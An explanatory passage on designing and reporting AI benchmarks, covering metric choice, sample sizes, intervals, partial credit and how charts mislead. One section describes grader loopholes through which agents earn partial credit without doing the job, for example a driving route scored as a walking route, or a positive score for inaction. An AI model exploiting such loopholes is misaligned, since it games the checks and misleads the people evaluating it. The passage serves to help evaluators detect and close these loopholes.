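Unclear requests are one reason why the two levels behave so differently. Benchmark designers try to make every task solvable, but a busy researcher may type half a sentence, ask for something impossible or run into a broken tool. Suppose that 15% of requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length, so that

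success rate = 0.85 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon the agent would have if every request were sound. The measured 50% horizon is then 0.7h, a loss of 30%. The measured 80% horizon falls from h/4 to h/16, because an agent that can never exceed 85% has hardly any room for other failures. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and tool errors to reach the 16 minutes, and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change the main conclusions.

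The two sets of task lengths may also refer to different people. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise, but most of them were new to the particular task. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If OpenAI's lengths describe its own experienced staff, and those staff are faster than the people Kwa and colleagues timed by the same factor, METR's 27 hours would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours on OpenAI's scale. The implied 2.2 hours falls inside that range, so this difference alone could close the gap at 50%. We don't know whether it does, because OpenAI's September report says only that the length is the time "a human" would take. Naam accepts that experts can be up to ten times faster but replies that the gaps at 80% are larger than that.

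Both the benchmark tasks and the company tasks were selected. As Naam points out, benchmarks favour work that a computer can grade, and this probably makes their horizons too long for ordinary work. Company records contain only what staff chose to delegate. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder problems of the same length, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents improve. Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends on OpenAI's trend from June to October, so this problem could affect it more than the claim that a gap exists. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

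At METR's pace, agents would close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam replies that horizons inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly. That is true of the 80% horizon but much less true of the 50% horizon. Either way, Naam's warning applies to anyone deciding what to delegate today: a model with a benchmark horizon of many hours may still fail one in five of the 15-minute jobs its users give it.

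## How should a benchmark be designed and reported?

Many misleading charts come from decisions made before any model is tested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark designers make those decisions. For the study, 29 expert reviewers read papers that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
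|---|---|
| Used exact match for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Used exact match and nothing else | 40.7% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

So readers of about five papers in six could not tell whether one model's lead over another was noise. The percentages are approximate because one reviewer judged most of the papers, and agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect) on a sample that two people reviewed. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

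Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, and say which parts of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability. If answers need a special format, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of work, not just those that are easy to collect.
4. When reusing an older benchmark, explain the changes and compare results on both versions.
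5. Check whether models have already seen the tasks, and keep some tasks private.
6. Report the number of tasks and the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Study the wrong answers to find out what causes them.
8. Explain why the score supports the claim.

A benchmark that follows all eight can still produce a misleading trend, because they don't specify which metric to plot or how to handle scores near zero.

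### Five models, five headlines

Suppose a benchmark has 200 bookkeeping tasks. Each has ten steps, such as matching a payment to an invoice, and one wrong step makes the accounts wrong. Five successive models get each step right 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 98% of the time, regardless of how they did on the other steps. The share of whole tasks each model gets right is its per-step rate raised to the tenth power.

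| Metric | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps correct | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | AI progress is stalling |
| Whole tasks correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 82% | AI suddenly learns bookkeeping |
| At least one of 8 attempts correct | 0.8% | 60% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% | Bookkeeping was solved two models ago |
| All 8 attempts correct | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 1.7% | 20% | AI still can't be trusted with the books |
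| Task length at 50% success | 1 step | 3 steps | 7 steps | 14 steps | 34 steps | AI ability is exploding |

All five rows describe the same models, and every number is correct. The headlines are wrong because each presents one row as a measure of general ability.

### Start with the question

The right row depends on what someone wants to know. A firm needs the share of whole tasks correct if it will check every set of accounts, or how often all eight attempts succeed if it won't check them. A researcher who wants early warning of future ability needs a number that changes while whole-task success is still near zero.

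Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives an example of a benchmark designed around the question it is meant to answer. To find out whether models learn from experience, Epoch has them play the same long board game repeatedly. The useful result is whether their scores rise from one game to the next, since a high score in the first game would not show that they had learned from playing.

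Suppose the bookkeeping benchmark is meant to test whether a small firm can save money by giving this work to a model and checking the results, and that such a firm breaks even when the model gets half of the tasks right. The designer should write down the question, the break-even point, and what the tasks leave out, such as tax advice.

The definition should also specify what help the model gets. GSM8K's school maths problems are meant to test reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. Its creators gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the benchmark by having models answer with an expression that the scoring software evaluates. Otherwise two testers can get different scores for the same model because only one supplied a calculator.

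### Include easy and hard tasks

Two hundred tasks of ten steps each are a poor choice for tracking progress, because weak models fail nearly all of them. Here is how the same five models would do on tasks of other lengths:

| Steps in the task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 82% |
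| 20 | 0% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 67% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 36% |
| Average | 6% | 22% | 38% | 54% | 74% |

With 40 tasks of each length, the average rises by 16 to 20 points per model. Model 1 already scores above the floor, and model 5 still has room to improve. But the nearly straight line is no more real than the jump, because its shape depends on how many tasks of each length the designer included, so the report should give the results for each length as well as the average.

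The designer also has to check that the tasks are as easy or hard as they look. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a statistical analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Trying the tasks on a few weak and strong models is a better guide.

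Existing exams can leave out an important kind of difficulty. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a maths competition whose problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand because calculators are banned. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### Fix two metrics in advance

A benchmark for tracking progress needs one metric for the outcome users care about and one continuous metric that starts improving earlier. For the bookkeeping tasks, these could be the share of whole tasks correct and the share of steps correct. A tester with access to the model's probabilities could replace the share of steps correct with the log-likelihood of the correct entries.

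How can a designer tell whether an early metric is any good? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose comparing how far apart it places different models with how much it fluctuates for a single model:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores near the end of training / average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

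Signal is the spread of scores across models trained with similar amounts of compute. Noise is how much one model's score varies between versions saved during the last part of training. If scores range from 30% to 42% across models and one model's score typically varies by 3 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 12/3, or 4. If it varies by only half a point, the ratio is 24. On ARC Challenge, scores across the last 30 saved versions of 1-billion-parameter models spanned 1.7 points, so a one-point lead may reflect only when training stopped.

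Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio on a common decision, choosing training data. They used models trained on 25 collections of text and checked how often small models ranked two collections in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. The small and large models agreed more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio (a correlation of 0.79). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well.

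They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. These are some of the results, with 150-million-parameter models as the small ones:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Same order, usual score | Same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
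| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

The improvement is largest on maths and programming, where small models almost never produce a correct answer. On GSM8K, the usual score did no better than tossing a coin.

However, the formula for "same order" uses the same metric for small and large models. The last column therefore shows that bits per byte on small models predicts bits per byte on large ones, but not whether it predicts which large model will solve more problems. This is a good reason to report the continuous metric alongside the outcome metric and never in place of it.

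Heineman and colleagues also found that 16 of MMLU's subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and ordered the models slightly more consistently. Low ratios may be a sign of faulty questions. Of 20 subjects where at least 5% of questions had errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, although about seven would be expected among them by chance because MMLU has only 57 subjects. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark measures. If current models all do equally badly at payroll, removing the payroll tasks would raise the ratio and hide a weakness that customers care about.

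Before testing begins, the designer should record both metrics and which one will be the headline. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, goes further and recommends preregistration, in which testers document and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model.

### Work out how many tasks you need

The number of tasks should come from the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. Miller gives this formula for a test that detects a true difference of δ 80% of the time, using the usual 5% standard of significance:

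n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts per task. ω² measures how much the gap between models A and B varies from task to task. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's result varies between attempts at the same task. The designer can estimate all three from a trial run. With the values in Miller's example (1/9, 1/6 and 1/6), the formula gives:

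| Smallest difference that matters | 1 attempt per task | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 155 tasks | 78 | 50 |
| 10 points | 349 tasks | 174 | 113 |
| 5 points | 1,395 tasks | 698 | 453 |

If firms would change systems only for a gain of 15 points, 200 bookkeeping tasks with one attempt each are enough to detect it. Detecting a 10-point gain takes three attempts at each task, and 200 tasks are too few to detect a 5-point gain, however many attempts the models make. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark, publishes the smallest detectable difference for each of its parts. These differences range from 0.8 to 8.7 points on a 100-point scale, so a three-point lead could be convincing on one part but not on another.

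Testers usually adjust their prompts before the final run, and they should do this on tasks that don't count toward the final score. NAAIMES suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but it calls this split a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. With 200 tasks, the split leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score and roughly doubles its standard error. For this benchmark, writing 30 extra tasks for tuning would be better than giving up about 150 of the real ones.

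### Try again when the score is near zero

Model 1 gets about one task in a thousand right, so it has an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 tasks. By the rule of three, a score of zero on that many tasks is consistent with any success rate up to about 1.5%.

Fifteen attempts per task would give a 95% chance of at least one success overall. Fifty attempts per task, or 10,000 in all, would produce about ten successes, which the tester could check by hand in case the grader had accepted a wrong answer. To avoid deciding which models to rerun after seeing the results, the tester can set a rule beforehand, such as giving 50 attempts per task to any model with fewer than five successes.

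The score should then be the average over all attempts, which is 0.1%. The share of tasks with at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 5%. Plotting the 5% beside the other models' single-attempt scores would make model 1 look fifty times better than it is.

### Publish what others need to check

Current reporting falls well short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where more than one had, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

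For the bookkeeping benchmark, a useful results file would have one row per attempt, listing the task's ID, the exact model version, the settings, whether the whole task was correct and how many steps were correct. Readers could then make paired comparisons, recalculate the score under another rule and see which tasks had different results between models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format for such records. A designer who keeps the tasks private to stop models memorising them can still publish the IDs and results.

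Evaluators should also state which kind of accuracy each interval describes. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The second is less certain, and some pairs of models that clearly differ on the first don't clearly differ on the second. A firm choosing a model to process its own invoices needs the interval for similar questions, because its invoices aren't in the benchmark.

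A change in scoring can by itself make results jump, for example if the testers decide after model 3 to forgive one wrong step per task.

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| One error allowed | 1% | 38% | 74% | 91% | 98% |
| Rule changes after model 3 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 91% | 98% |

In the bottom row, the score jumps 56 points between models 3 and 4. When both models are scored under the same rule, the gain is 25 points or less, whichever rule is used. Testers who change a rule should give the benchmark a new version number and rescore the old models, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it changed ARC-AGI-3's scoring.

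### A report that is harder to misread

Suppose the testers also gave the 200 tasks to working bookkeepers. The main results would fit in one table:

| | Whole tasks correct | 95% interval | Steps correct | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1% | 0.05–0.18% | 50% | 50 |
| Model 2 | 11% | 7–16% | 80% | 1 |
| Model 3 | 35% | 29–42% | 90% | 1 |
| Model 4 | 60% | 53–67% | 95% | 1 |
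| Model 5 | 82% | 76–87% | 98% | 1 |
| Bookkeepers | 90% | 85–93% | 99% | 1 |

Under it, the testers could write: "Errors per step have fallen by half or more with each model. Model 4 was the first to pass 50%, the point at which a firm that checks every task breaks even. Model 5 still gets about one task in five wrong, so firms should not use it unchecked. These results do not show whether progress is speeding up."

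A journalist could still write "AI suddenly learns bookkeeping" or "AI progress is stalling", but the steps column would contradict the first headline and the whole-task column would contradict the second. The break-even point explains why the rise from 35% to 60% matters more to firms than the equally large rise before it.

### Credit for work nobody can use

One problem with partial credit is that models can earn it without doing the job. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on 108 long computer tasks, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. To make the partial score trustworthy, the designers had to look for loopholes. For example, if a task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route can earn credit. The designers also looked for correct work that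 the grader would reject.

Some credit rewards doing nothing. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), some checkpoints verify that the model has left existing files alone, so a system that completed no tasks at all still got a small positive score. A designer can measure this by running a program that takes no action. If its score is b, the correction is the same as for guessing:

adjusted score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

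If inaction earns 20%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

Work can also be mostly right and still harmful. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking tasks. In all eight attempts at one task, Gemini 4 Argon paid out the correct total of $40,000 but divided it wrongly among the recipients. Rupawalla's scoring rule gives zero to any attempt that fails a mandatory requirement, such as getting approval before making a payment.

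That rule stops models from earning credit for dangerous work, but it can also make progress look sudden again. On tasks without follow-up instructions, only 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's 200 attempts scored between zero and full marks, so its "partial" score was almost pass/fail. A separate count of correct steps, without the penalty, would be a better early signal of progress.

### Too many numbers to choose from

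Reporting several metrics lets a company advertise whichever one flatters its model. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines four for the same runs. Imagine a task with two checkpoints, where a model gets all four steps of the first right and three of the six steps of the second. The four metrics give:

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole task correct | 0% |
| Checkpoints fully correct | 50% |
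| Steps correct, averaged by checkpoint | 75% |
| Steps correct overall | 70% |

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. On Rupawalla's tasks without follow-up instructions, Gemini beat Opus on average score, 0.51 to 0.44, but Opus fully completed more attempts, 42.0% to 38.5%. The intervals overlap widely, so either lead could be due to chance, but each company could truthfully say that its model scored higher. Naming the headline metric in advance removes most of the freedom to pick a favorable one, as long as the report includes the other metrics whatever the results.

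### The price of long tasks

Long tasks are expensive, especially when the score depends on how long people take. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work. At $300 an hour, that is $960,000, before the cost of writing the tasks and checking the answers. Some attempts will also fail, and METR's method does not use the times from failed attempts.

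The tasks may be out of date by the time they are ready. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, a team that spends a year building tasks five times as long as today's horizon will finish with tasks that new models can already do more than half the time.

Designers can save money by timing a random sample of tasks and estimating the rest, though the intervals should be wider. They can also use finished jobs with recorded hours, as the Remote Labor Index does. Often they don't need times. For example, whether a firm saves money on bookkeeping depends on the success rate and the cost of checking, so the designer could spend the timing budget on paying bookkeepers to grade the work.

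### A checklist for reading someone else's chart

- **What counts as success?** Look for the scoring rule, and whether one small error makes a whole answer wrong.
- **How many tasks and attempts?** If a model scored zero, divide 3 by the number of independent tasks to see how high its true rate could be.
- **Are there intervals?** Without them, treat a lead of a few points on a test with a few hundred tasks as unproven.
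- **What are the axes?** Check for logarithms, and for large gaps between the models on the horizontal axis.
- **Did anything change along the line?** Compare the test version, scoring rule, software setup and number of attempts for every point.
- **What do other metrics show?** Look for both a whole-task score and a continuous score on the same runs.
- **What are the reference points?** Find the scores for guessing, for doing nothing and for people who took the same test.
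- **Could the models have seen the answers?** Check whether the tasks are public and when they came out.
- **Who chose the metric, and when?** Be more cautious if the company that made the model picked it after seeing the results.
- **Does the headline match the test?** "Completed 82% of these 200 tasks" is a much smaller claim than "can do bookkeeping".
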